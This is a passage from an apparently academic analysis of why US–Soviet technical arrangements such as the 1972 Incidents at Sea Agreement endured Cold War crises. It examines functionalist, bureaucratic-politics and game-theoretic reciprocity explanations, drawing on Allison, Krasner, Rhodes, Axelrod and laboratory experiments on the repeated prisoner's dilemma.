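Naval safety suited functionalism unusually well because officers on both sides already followed common technical practices. Long before the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, international collision regulations specified which ship should give way and what lights and sound signals to use. The agreement required commanders to observe the letter and spirit of those regulations. American and Soviet officers could therefore discuss an incident in terms they already shared, plotting the two ships' courses and speeds on a chart and asking which ship should have turned.

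Shared rules could still be abused. An aircraft carrier normally has to steam into the wind to launch aircraft, and under the ordinary rules it had to give way to a ship crossing from its starboard side. A Soviet captain could therefore disrupt American flight operations by crossing from that side and insisting on his right of way. Any experienced officer would have recognised the trick, and the 1972 ban on hindering flight operations dealt with it directly.

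Neither side had much reason to prefer one answer to most of these questions. Whether ships pass to port or to starboard does not affect the balance of power, as long as both captains expect the same thing. This helps explain why the naval staffs could finish their work so quickly.

The talks on detecting nuclear tests went very differently. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether it was possible to police a test ban. The hardest part was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and they had data from only one fully contained underground test, a US test in Nevada the year before. After seven weeks they agreed on a design for a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they thought could identify most explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious tremors that the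 instruments could not identify.

At that point the conference seemed to support Mitrany's theory. But after more US underground explosions in October, American seismologists concluded that the proposed network would miss or misidentify more such explosions than the experts had thought. When American negotiators presented these results in January 1959, Soviet officials suspected that the United States was trying to get out of the agreement. Experts from the two sides met again late that year but issued separate reports, and President Eisenhower complained of "politically guided" Soviet experts.

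The formal question was how many tremors a year the instruments would fail to identify, but the answer determined how many foreign inspectors would travel around the Soviet Union. The Soviets feared spies and wanted few inspections, while the Americans feared secret tests and wanted more. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering two or three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven, though neither figure came from seismology. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

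In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts, again including seismologists from both blocs, to study how countries might exchange earthquake data. The group kept meeting through the worst years of US–Soviet relations in the early 1980s. Its members worked on similar physics to the experts of 1958, but they did not have to decide how many inspectors each country should admit. This comparison supports the weaker form of separability. Experts' ability to keep politics out seems to depend less on their discipline than on what their answer would oblige a government to do.

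### How American ideas reached Soviet policy

*The emergence of cooperation* (Emanuel Adler, 1992) describes experts who had more influence than the Geneva scientists because they changed what governments wanted, rather than advising governments that had already decided. Adler calls them an epistemic community, meaning specialists who share beliefs about how some part of the world works and what policy should follow. In the United States of the late 1950s and early 1960s, they were economists, physicists and strategists developing a theory of nuclear arms control.

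The experts first gained influence because no leader had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Expectations about such a war had to come from abstract models, which the experts built.

One of their conclusions was that defences against missiles might make both countries less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200. A defence able to stop 200 missiles would be almost useless against a full attack, because 800 would get through, but it could stop all 200 missiles the victim had left to retaliate with. The side with the defence might then be tempted to strike first in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, might want to strike even sooner. The rival could also build more missiles, which is the arms-race problem Nye described.

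In Adler's account, American experts developed this idea in competition with others who favoured defences, the US government then adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it passed to the Soviet Union through scientific meetings and official talks. Soviet leaders did not accept it at once. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defensive weapons were the moral kind. Five years later, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two small defensive sites.

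The causal claim is difficult to establish. Kosygin's government may have learned from the Americans, but it also had more ordinary reasons to sign. Missile defence was expensive, and by 1972 the United States was building a system that Soviet engineers might have struggled to match. A government that wants to stop an arms race it expects to lose will find an argument against racing attractive. The best evidence of learning would be Soviet documents from before the American programme got under way that showed officials already using this argument among themselves.

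Adler's experts, unlike Mitrany's, work through politics. They win arguments inside one government, and that government carries their ideas to its rival. An arrangement built this way lasts as long as people who accept the ideas keep advising those in power. The ABM Treaty survived the crises of the early 1980s and the end of the Soviet Union, but American officials who rejected its premise withdrew the United States from it in 2002.

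US–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s is a less encouraging example. The study *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* credits a network of scientists and strategists with supporting three kinds of joint programme. Many of the initiatives later faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. Experts may therefore be better at starting cooperation than at protecting it. The regime theorists' idea of learning has the same problem, since officials may not believe what their predecessors learned.

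### Conditions for insulation

A functionalist would first look for a standard of good work that both sides accepted before they began to negotiate. Naval officers had one in the collision regulations. The Geneva scientists had the general principles of seismology, but so little data on underground explosions that a few new tests could upset their conclusions.

The answers must also leave the balance of advantage roughly where it was. A question can be harmless when an agreement is signed but later come to affect that balance. If one navy had come to depend on very close surveillance, for example, a rule about staying well clear would have started to favour the other.

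Technical cooperation survives a crisis only if governments have little to gain by withholding it. After Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan announced that the United States would not renew technical agreements with the Soviet Union on energy and on science and technology. American officials could treat that cooperation as a benefit to the Soviet Union and withdraw it. It would have been much harder to punish Moscow by ending cooperation to prevent collisions at sea, because that would also have endangered American sailors.

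Finally, the specialists need enough authority to settle problems themselves and enough privacy to admit mistakes. The Soviet admiral who promised to punish his pilot could do so because he had the authority and the exchange was private. If he had needed the foreign ministry's permission, the pilot's mistake would have become another issue in a diplomatic dispute.

Where these conditions hold, functionalists should expect a crisis to damage the ceremonies around an arrangement before the work itself. The plainer reviews of 1980 and 1981 fit this pattern. The Soviet withdrawal in 1985 does not, because Weinberger had dropped only the social events, which should have been dispensable. A functionalist might answer that officers speak more frankly after a dinner together, so the dinners were part of the work. That may be true, but if functionalists count anything whose loss disrupts an arrangement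 as part of its task, no evidence could count against their theory.

The incidents in the Barents Sea in April 1980 are also difficult for functionalism to explain, because the two navies had by then worked under the same rules for almost eight years. Soviet captains presumably knew how to keep clear of the *Harlan County*, but they also needed a reason to do so, and functionalists say less about where that reason comes from.

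## How bureaucratic politics explains durability

Theories of bureaucratic politics explain a government's behavior by the different aims of its agencies and officials. For example, a captain may keep clear of a rival's ship because his own admirals will punish him if he doesn't. The admirals may care because they negotiated the rules and will have to answer for his conduct at the next review.

### Routines and bargaining

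Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the best-known version of this approach to explain why the United States blockaded Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Most analysts explained such decisions as though a country were one person choosing the best means to an end. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) compared these analysts to people who watch a chess game on a screen and assume one player is moving the pieces. Several organisations might instead be moving their own pieces by fixed routines, or several players might be bargaining over every move.

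In Allison's organisational process model, a leader in a crisis can choose only among routines that agencies already know, because hundreds of people cannot act together without practice. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy at first wanted an air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and they insisted on extensive bombing because American manuals listed the missiles as mobile. A closer look in the second week showed that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

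Under this model, an agency will do next year roughly what it did this year. It may even continue a project after the costs exceed the benefits. President Franklin Roosevelt, who knew the Navy well, complained that trying to change anything in it was "like punching a feather bed". Large changes usually follow a disaster, a long period of tight budgets or a sudden increase in funding.

Agencies also try to make outsiders more predictable. Allies do this through treaties and regular contact between ministries, and Allison thought that accepted practices could do the same between enemies. With a ban on simulated attacks, for instance, an American captain has less to guess about when a Soviet destroyer approaches. A navy might want rules for dealing with its rival because, like a settled budget, they make its work more predictable.

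In Allison's bureaucratic politics model, government decisions result from bargaining among officials. Each official sees a problem from the perspective of his own job, hence the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". Officials take part through action-channels, the regular procedures that determine who has a say and which department carries out the decision. They handle hundreds of issues and lose influence when they lose a fight, so they have to pick fights they can win. This bargaining may produce an outcome nobody wanted. On 4 October 1962 an interagency committee ordered a spy flight over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force then argued over whose pilots should fly it. The flight that found the missiles took place on 14 October.

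Allison and Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972) later combined the two models. Routine can explain why an arrangement continues while senior officials aren't paying attention to it, and bargaining can explain what happens to it when they are.

### What agencies want

Morton Halperin argues in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* that an action that looks like a deliberate signal to another country may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the US government. The naval review of May 1980 could be an example. Soviet officers might have taken the absence of the usual outings as a measured rebuke, when the Americans had compromised between holding a normal review and postponing it.

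Halperin's central idea is an agency's "organizational essence", which is its dominant group's view of what its mission should be. Agencies fight hardest for work close to that essence and may neglect the rest. They also want autonomy, and will sometimes accept less money in return for more control over how they spend it. Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) summarises the interests this school attributes to agencies as budget, autonomy, morale and scope.

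The Incidents at Sea Agreement served a navy's interests on all these counts. It governed how warships were handled, which is central to a navy's essence. It let the two navies deal with each other directly, without diplomats present. It cost very little and did not limit shipbuilding, whereas a treaty capping the number of carriers would have threatened the navy's budget. It also gave admirals a small diplomatic role, which probably didn't hurt their standing.

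### How an agency keeps an arrangement alive

According to this explanation, an arrangement lasts only if some agency gains from it. The gain has to reach the people who do the work or their chiefs, because a benefit spread over the whole country gives no official a particular reason to defend the arrangement. Fewer collisions benefited everyone, but they mattered most to the officers who would otherwise have had to explain the damage.

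The agency must also control the routine. If naval attachés pass on the reports and naval staffs put the annual review in their calendars, the arrangement continues unless somebody intervenes. To stop it, an opponent has to learn about the review, object in time and get an order issued. Even a president may find it hard to override a routine. Allison suspected that the Navy never carried out Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, though he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

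An arrangement is harder to attack when it has allies elsewhere in government. The political scientist Robert Art, quoted in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994), thought that officials would usually get their way on "bread and butter issues" that interested neither the president nor the important members of Congress. On other issues, their success would depend on their allies in Congress, whether their own chiefs would fight for them, and how determined the president was.

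Finally, stopping the arrangement must not be worth the effort for any rival. Suppose an official would gain *G* from stopping it, has a probability *p* of winning the argument, and would use up *C* in time, favours and reputation whether he won or lost. He will try only if *pG* is greater than *C*.

Let *G* be 10, *p* be 0.3 and *C* be 5. The opponent's expected gain is 3, which is less than *C*, so he leaves the arrangement alone. If the Soviet Union invades a neighbour, a visible punishment becomes more attractive and *G* might rise to 15, but his expected gain is 4.5, still less than *C*. Now suppose that relations are calm and *G* is back at 10, but the opponent has been appointed the agency's superior and has a 0.8 chance of getting his way. His expected gain is 8, so he acts, and the arrangement that survived the invasion probably fails.

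### Owners and vetoes

Bureaucratic politics adds a cause of failure that neither regime theory nor functionalism would predict. An arrangement may fail because a senior official outside the agency responsible for it has taken an interest in it, even though the hazard and the technical work are unchanged. Weinberger's decision to drop the social events in 1985 looks like such a case, since the United States had as much reason as before to avoid collisions.

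Under this theory, small legal details also matter. The 1972 naval agreement renewed itself every three years unless one side gave notice, so an American opponent would have had to persuade the government to give notice. The technical agreements that Reagan let lapse over Poland needed renewing, so their opponents only had to persuade the government not to sign a renewal. The functionalist explanation fits their lapse equally well, so the case does not distinguish between the two explanations.

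The other arrangements differed in who ran them. The Pentagon's command centre ran the American end of the hotline, but its main user was the president, so other officials had little hope of closing it. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement gave no agency much regular work, which should have made it easy to neglect but also meant there was no yearly meeting for an angry official to cancel. The State Department runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington, while the Ministry of Defence runs the one in Moscow. A dispute between American diplomats and soldiers could therefore disrupt the American end of the link even when the two countries had no quarrel.

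### Krasner on the president's power

Krasner thought Allison and his followers had badly underestimated presidents. A president appoints the heads of the main agencies, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss anyone who resists. He also influences the things agencies want. For example, when Nixon left Secretary of State William Rogers in the background during the opening to China, morale at the State Department suffered.

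Officials also did not always take the positions their departments' interests would predict. During the missile crisis Defense Secretary McNamara was among the less warlike advisers, while Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president and had no departmental interests at stake. In 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy over Vietnam, while the secretary of state sided with the military. Krasner also reexamined the ten-day delay to the flight over Cuba and found that the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force accounted for only five of those days. Engine failure and bad weather accounted for the rest.

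Krasner thought agencies sometimes determined policy, but only when the president was not paying attention. He also accepted that Allison was more convincing about how agencies carry out decisions than about how leaders make them. Much of this is compatible with the ownership mechanism, which needs only a president with more pressing concerns. A study of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war by the CIA (2012) describes Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, dominating foreign policy in every region and bypassing the agencies when it suited them. Yet the naval staffs worked out the 1972 agreement largely by themselves. Krasner could reply that Nixon let them do so and could easily have stopped them.

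A harder problem for the theory is that presidents may have wanted the arrangement to last. Krasner points out that agencies pay attention to a president's values even when he isn't focused on their work. If Nixon, Carter and Reagan all preferred fewer accidents at sea, the Navy's ownership may have contributed little to the arrangement's survival. The best evidence for bureaucratic politics would be a case in which a president or his closest advisers leaned towards suspending an arrangement and the owning agency talked them out of it or quietly carried on.

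### Bendor and Hammond on the logic

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) argued that both models rested on unclear assumptions. Allison did not say plainly whether his officials were fully rational, and both models seemed to involve many people with conflicting goals. Bendor and Hammond therefore thought merging the two models was probably a mistake. The bargaining model also had so many variables that it was almost impossible to tell what each one contributed.

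They also showed that simple routines need not produce steady behaviour. For example, a rule could set each year's decision, expressed as a number, at 3.7 times *x* times (1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous year's number. If the first number is 0.4, the next five are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The rule involves no chance, but anyone who saw only the results would probably think they were random. Navies don't run their reviews by such a formula, but the example undermines Allison's assumption that an organisation following fixed rules will do much the same thing each year.

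Durability therefore depends on the content of the routine. Suppose a navy's standing orders were to protest every violation and to cancel the annual review after five violations in one year. Officers could end the arrangement just by following those orders, without anyone having decided to end it. Tit-for-tat, one of Bendor and Hammond's examples, is almost as simple, but it leads to either unbroken cooperation or unbroken hostility, depending on the partner.

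Their criticism of bargaining resembles Krasner's. They asked why a president would bargain with people he had appointed and could dismiss, and complained that Allison had said surprisingly little about hierarchy. They also separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about facts. An official who wanted to postpone the 1980 review may have cared about collisions as much as any admiral did, but doubted that missing one meeting would cause any. The Navy could have won him over with evidence, and we could then infer little about its bargaining power from the outcome.

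These objections damage Allison's general models more than the narrower claim about owners and vetoes, which uses only a few variables and makes hierarchy central. A superior can stop an arrangement more easily than an official in another department. But the narrower claim has a similar weakness if scholars identify the owner and the veto only after they know what happened. They need to establish beforehand who ran the meetings, who had to approve them and what each office stood to gain. Allison revised his book in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the new edition left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

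### Rhodes's test on the US Navy

Edward Rhodes tested the theory on the US Navy, where it should have worked best. The Navy has three rival communities, known internally as unions: aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The Chief of Naval Operations, its senior officer, came from one of the three and had great influence over what the Navy bought. If jobs and loyalties determine policy, the Navy should have bought more aircraft under an aviator and more submarines under a submariner.

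For the budgets of 1956 to 1988, Rhodes used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each of several factors. In simplified form, his model was:

aircraft's share of procurement = *a* + *b*₁(aviator) + *b*₂(submariner) + *b*₃(war) + *b*₄(year)

The aviator term equals 1 when an aviator was chief and 0 otherwise, and the submariner and war terms work the same way. Surface sailors are the baseline, so *b*₁ measures how much more of the budget went to aircraft under an aviator than under a surface sailor. The theory predicts *b*₁ will be clearly above zero. Rhodes found no significant effect of the chief's background. The only significant result was that aircraft's share declined over time, whoever was in charge.

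Rhodes ran similar tests on the tonnage of new ships from 1953 to 1988 and on changes in the make-up of the fleet from 1950 to 1986, and again found no support for the theory. If anything, submariners seemed to build fewer submarines. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor who led the Navy when it concluded the 1972 agreement, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. Rhodes checked this and found that aircraft received an average of 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under the three chiefs before him, a difference too small to be meaningful. Under his immediate predecessor, the share was only 31.6 per cent.

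The Navy's choices could be predicted from its leaders' ideas about naval war, particularly those of Alfred Thayer Mahan, the nineteenth-century American officer who taught that concentrated battle fleets decide control of the sea. Rhodes concluded that the contest for dominance was more between ideas than between interests.

The test is limited because few officers held the top post in those years. No submariner did between 1947 and 1982, so the estimates for submariners rest on a short period. Rhodes was also studying rivalry inside the Navy, and aviators and surface sailors could disagree about budgets and still agree that they did not want Soviet ships crossing a carrier's bow during flight operations. Even so, if an admiral's background did not predict how he spent billions of dollars, the theory's claims about a cheap agreement on seamanship deserve some caution. Officers may have defended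 that agreement because they believed in it, and Nye's account of learning or the functionalist account of shared professional standards would explain that better than the Navy's institutional interests would.

### Does the model fit Moscow?

Allison built his models mostly on evidence from Washington, where agencies compete fairly openly and can seek support from Congress and the press. Soviet officials had no independent legislature to turn to, and the Communist Party controlled their careers. The Politburo, the Party's ruling body, could settle a dispute much more completely than an American president usually could.

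Allison nevertheless thought that the organisational model helped explain Soviet weapons. The Soviet air force was weak within the military, and the country built fewer long-range bombers in the 1950s than American intelligence had predicted. The ground forces controlled the missiles until 1960. They expected to fight in Europe and had little interest in other continents, so the Soviet Union was slow to build intercontinental missiles but acquired enough medium-range ones to destroy its European targets three times over. These explanations are plausible, but Allison inferred the motives from the weapons. A Soviet leader who feared Germany more than the United States might have built much the same force.

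Soviet agencies were in some respects better placed than American ones to protect an arrangement. Admiral Gorshkov commanded the Soviet navy from 1956 to 1985, so he was in charge both when the agreement was signed and when flight 007 was lost. American naval chiefs usually served about four years. Soviet officers also kept military information from their own civilians. At the SALT talks, a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats. If civilians knew so little about what the armed forces were doing, not many of them could have interfered with a naval agreement.

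Secrecy makes the bureaucratic explanation hard to check. Scholars can often trace an argument in the Pentagon through memos and interviews, but on the Soviet side they mostly see the result. A navy that had won a bureaucratic fight would look the same from outside as one that was following orders.

An arrangement also needs protection in both capitals. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a crisis without anyone vetoing the arrangement, and the two chances are independent. It then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving one crisis and only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving five. A strong owner in Washington would not have been enough if any angry official in Moscow could have overruled the Soviet navy.

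### Ownership and insulation

On this theory, hostility elsewhere will not disrupt an arrangement if one agency in each country runs it, values it and can continue it without new approval. The arrangement is less protected when several agencies must agree before a meeting can take place, as in the first US–China talks on AI in 2024, because any one of them may be able to delay the meeting.

The leader's attitude to the agency that runs an arrangement also matters. Tallo argues, in a dissertation on how leaders organise foreign policy, that those who value control above competence tend to exclude or politicise the bureaucracy, and that the choice depends on how much they trust it. An arrangement that relies on an agency's independence is therefore at risk when a distrustful leader takes office, even if that leader has no opinion about the arrangement.

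Where a crisis happens also matters. The invasion of Afghanistan kept American diplomats and politicians busy with matters unrelated to ships. A confrontation at sea would draw the same people into the Navy's business, and once they were reading the reports, they might ask about the dinners. An obscure arrangement is less likely to attract such attention, but if few senior officials know what it does, the people who run it may have trouble finding anyone to defend it.

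## Reciprocity in game theory and laboratory experiments

An arrangement with no strong defender in either government might still last if each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind. Under tit-for-tat, a navy keeps its distance at the first encounter and afterwards does whatever the other navy did last time. Officials who don't value the arrangement for its own sake still have reason to comply if they expect a breach to do them more harm later than good now.

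### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose two warships meet, and each captain can cooperate by staying clear or defect by moving in for a closer look. If both stay clear, each gets 3 points, the reward *R*. If both move in, each gets 1, the punishment *P*. If only one moves in, that captain gets 5, the temptation *T*, and the other gets 0, the sucker's payoff *S*.

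In a single encounter, each captain does better by moving in, whether the other moves in (1 instead of 0) or does not (5 instead of 3). Both therefore move in and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had.

Repeated encounters let each captain punish the other. Let *w* be the weight a captain puts on the next encounter compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the captain is impatient or doubts there will be a next encounter. Getting *R* every time is then worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + …, which equals *R*/(1 − *w*).

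Now suppose the other ship plays tit-for-tat. A captain who always defects gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Steady cooperation is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

He could also alternate, defecting once, cooperating while he takes the retaliation, and then defecting again. His payoffs would be *T*, *S*, *T*, *S* and so on, worth (*T* + *wS*)/(1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation is at least as good as this if

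*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if *w* is at least as large as both figures, which here means at least 2/3. Checking these two ways of cheating is enough because tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last move. If *w* is 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, steady defection 6.5 and alternating about 7.8, so a captain with that weight would break the rules every other time.

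Ships that meet many times a year easily pass this test. If a government values a benefit one year away at 90 per cent of the same benefit today, and its ships meet the rival's 50 times a year, *w* is about 0.998. If the occasion to cooperate comes only once in ten years, *w* is about 0.35. With these payoffs, reciprocity could support the rules of the Incidents at Sea Agreement but not the emergency duties in the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Governments would need another reason to carry out those duties, such as an immediate fear of war.

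A fixed end date also undermines cooperation. Neither side can punish a breach at the last encounter, so both should defect then. That makes defection at the second-last encounter safe too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. Most of the US–Soviet arrangements avoided this problem by having no end date.

Even a high *w* does not guarantee cooperation. If one side always defects, the other's best response is also to defect, so permanent hostility is stable too. The model shows when two rivals could keep an arrangement going, but not how they came to trust each other enough to start.

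### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a good way to play the game without knowing the other player's strategy. He asked game theory experts to submit computer programs, received 14 from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, and added one that chose at random. According to *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003), each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance.

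The simplest program, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. The Axelrod library's *Overview of strategies* lists an entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi second. Tit-for-tat averaged about 504 points a match, while two programs that cooperated throughout would have scored 600 each. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. The lowest-scoring of the eight averaged 472 points, and the best of the other programs averaged 401.

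Axelrod then published the results and held a second tournament. He received 62 entries from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again, although every entrant knew it had won the first.

How lenient a strategy can be and still do well depends on the strategies it faces. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its leniency.

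The scoring also helped tit-for-tat. Axelrod ranked programs by total points, and tit-for-tat won by doing fairly well against almost everyone. It would have done badly if he had counted matches won, because it defects only after its partner has and so can never outscore that partner in a match. This makes the result harder to apply to superpowers, since many realists think rival states care about doing better than each other. Axelrod's game does not describe a navy that would accept a collision as long as the other ship came off worse.

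### Errors and echoes

Axelrod's programs always carried out their moves correctly and received accurate information about their partners' moves. At sea, a pilot may misjudge his height, or a lookout the distance to another ship. Game theorists call errors in carrying out or observing a move "noise", and such errors can make cooperation look like cheating.

Suppose both navies play tit-for-tat and a Soviet ship comes too close on Monday by mistake. On Tuesday the American ship copies that move and comes too close, while the Soviet ship copies what the American ship did on Monday and stays clear. On Wednesday they swap roles. They keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points each, until another mistake either restores cooperation or starts a run in which both defect.

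Over a long series, all four combinations of moves become equally common. Each side cooperates half the time and averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3, as if both were tossing coins. Better seamanship reduces errors, but this only delays the decline. If each move goes wrong with probability *e*, a given ship cooperates at the *n*th meeting with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this falls to about 68 per cent after 50 meetings and 57 per cent after 100.

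The naval agreement kept working for decades, and US officials said incidents became rarer. Either mistakes were extremely rare or the navies were not following strict tit-for-tat.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three ways of dealing with errors. One, generous tit-for-tat, overlooks some defections. If each side overlooks one defection in ten, a single mistake leads to nine retaliatory moves on average before one side overlooks a defection. If each overlooks one in three, the average is two. Greater generosity would be risky, because a patient cheat could exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Against a player who overlooks a share *g* of defections, the cheat averages (5 + 3*g*)/2 points, which is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation once *g* is above 1/3.

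Contrite tit-for-tat requires the side that made the mistake to accept retaliation without retaliating in turn. After its error on Monday, the Soviet ship stays clear on Tuesday while the American ship retaliates. The Soviet ship stays clear again on Wednesday because its own error provoked the retaliation. The American ship also stays clear on Wednesday, copying what the Soviet ship did on Tuesday, so both are cooperating again.

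The third strategy, Pavlov, switches its choice whenever its last payoff was low. After both sides have defected, both switch back to cooperation.

Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had. Contrition works only if the side at fault knows it is at fault. If an American lookout reported a close pass that never happened, the US Navy would retaliate, and Soviet officers, having done nothing wrong, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked breach.

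### How people play with errors

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a version of this game for money. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but saw only the final version of their partner's, so they could not tell whether a defection was deliberate.

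In the sessions with the smallest benefit, the threshold for tit-for-tat would have been 2/3 without errors, well below the 7/8 chance of continuing. With errors, the only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, was for both always to defect. Players in those sessions cooperated 32 per cent of the time. In the sessions with benefits of 4, 5 and 8 points, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated 49, 61 and 59 per cent of the time, respectively.

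Few of the cooperators used tit-for-tat. When the benefit was 8 points, the researchers estimated that 7 per cent of players used it and 20 per cent used tit-for-two-tats. In games with errors, players who had been cooperating let a partner's first defection pass 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent without errors. Once they began punishing, they returned to cooperation in 32 per cent of the rounds in which they could have done so, compared with 19 per cent without errors. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. No player appeared to use Pavlov, perhaps because it seems odd to cooperate just after both players have defected.

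The more patient strategy, tit-for-two-tats, did only slightly better than strict tit-for-tat, with an expected payoff of 29.7 points against 29.0, given how the others played. A player who never cooperated again after one defection could expect only 24.0, and one who always defected 21.0. For a navy, treating one bad incident as the end of the agreement would be a serious mistake.

Yet the researchers estimated that 23 per cent of players in those sessions always defected. They attributed this to players expecting the worst, never trying to cooperate, and so never learning that cooperation would leave them better off. Errors make the false belief harder to correct, because a partner's cooperative move might also be an accident. A government convinced that its rival always cheats could make the same mistake for years.

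Fudenberg and colleagues also tested whether lenient players were kinder by having players divide money with a stranger at the end. Those who gave more had been no more lenient in the game, so leniency seems to have been a calculation about future payoffs. This makes the result more relevant to governments, which seldom act out of kindness to a rival. The result also appears reliable, since FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records a successful replication by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

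However, the players earned only about $22 each and spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each decision. When the benefit was 8 points, defecting first and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy they used. None of the players seems to have found this strategy, but a navy with a planning staff might.

### What a yearly review adds

When the benefit was 8 points, halving the error rate from 1/8 to 1/16 raised cooperation from 59 to 82 per cent. With no errors, cooperation was 78 per cent, which was not significantly different from the rate with 1/16 errors. Two rivals may therefore gain a lot by reducing errors even if they cannot eliminate them.

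Officers at a review meeting can establish that a pass was misjudged, though only after it has happened. Suppose that 100 encounters include 5 deliberate breaches and 10 honest mistakes that look just like them. An apparent breach has a one-in-three chance of being deliberate, so a navy that retaliates every time will usually be punishing an accident. If officers compare charts and photographs and explain 8 of the 10 mistakes, 7 apparent breaches remain, of which 5 are deliberate. A navy that retaliates only against those 7 will be right about 71 per cent of the time.

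This works only if both navies wait for the explanation before they retaliate, which requires some of the leniency that Fudenberg and colleagues observed. An incident just after one review might otherwise go unexplained for nearly a year, so the reports through naval attachés can settle cases sooner.

The Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's violation and promised to punish him was being contrite in the game theorists' sense. But cheats can also claim to have made a mistake. Some players at Harvard reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer. An excuse is therefore more convincing if the side making it sacrifices something or the other side can check it. Punishing a pilot is a sacrifice, but the Americans could not easily confirm that it had happened. They could check photographs and ships' tracks against their own records.

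The rise from 59 to 82 per cent supports the regime theorists' case for continuing the meetings during a crisis, but it is not an estimate of what the naval reviews achieved. The experimenters lowered the error rate before play began and told everyone what it was, whereas a review reinterprets encounters that have already happened.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), Keohane distinguished specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, the rough balance of favours over time that regime theorists expect among states with shared norms. Tit-for-tat is an extreme form of specific reciprocity. Keohane made the distinction because scholars of trade, diplomacy and game theory were using "reciprocity" to mean different things.

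In the prisoner's dilemma, all defections are equally serious, but officers at sea must decide what counts as an equal response to a bomber flying low over a carrier. Each side may also judge the breaches against it to be more serious than the other side does. If each navy thinks every breach against it is 10 per cent worse than the other side believes, and responds to match, the tenth response will be about 2.6 times as serious as the first breach, although both navies think they have only matched each other.

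Diffuse reciprocity avoids this because neither side insists on an exact match. It works well among allies, who expect to do each other many favours. Between enemies, the side that does more than its share may get nothing in return. Keohane saw weaknesses in both forms of reciprocity and thought institutions could help governments combine the two forms.

The naval agreement combined them to some extent. Each navy protested particular breaches, as specific reciprocity requires, but the two took turns as hosts without trying to match the cost of every dinner and excursion. When Weinberger dropped the social events in 1985, strict tit-for-tat would have led the Soviets to drop them the next time they hosted. Instead they responded much more strongly, by pulling out of the talks altogether.

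Diffuse reciprocity also makes it harder to insulate an arrangement from other disputes. If governments balance favours across the whole relationship, the United States can respond to an invasion by withholding cooperation at sea. Under specific reciprocity, it should respond to a breach at sea only with measures at sea.

### Keeping issues apart or linking them

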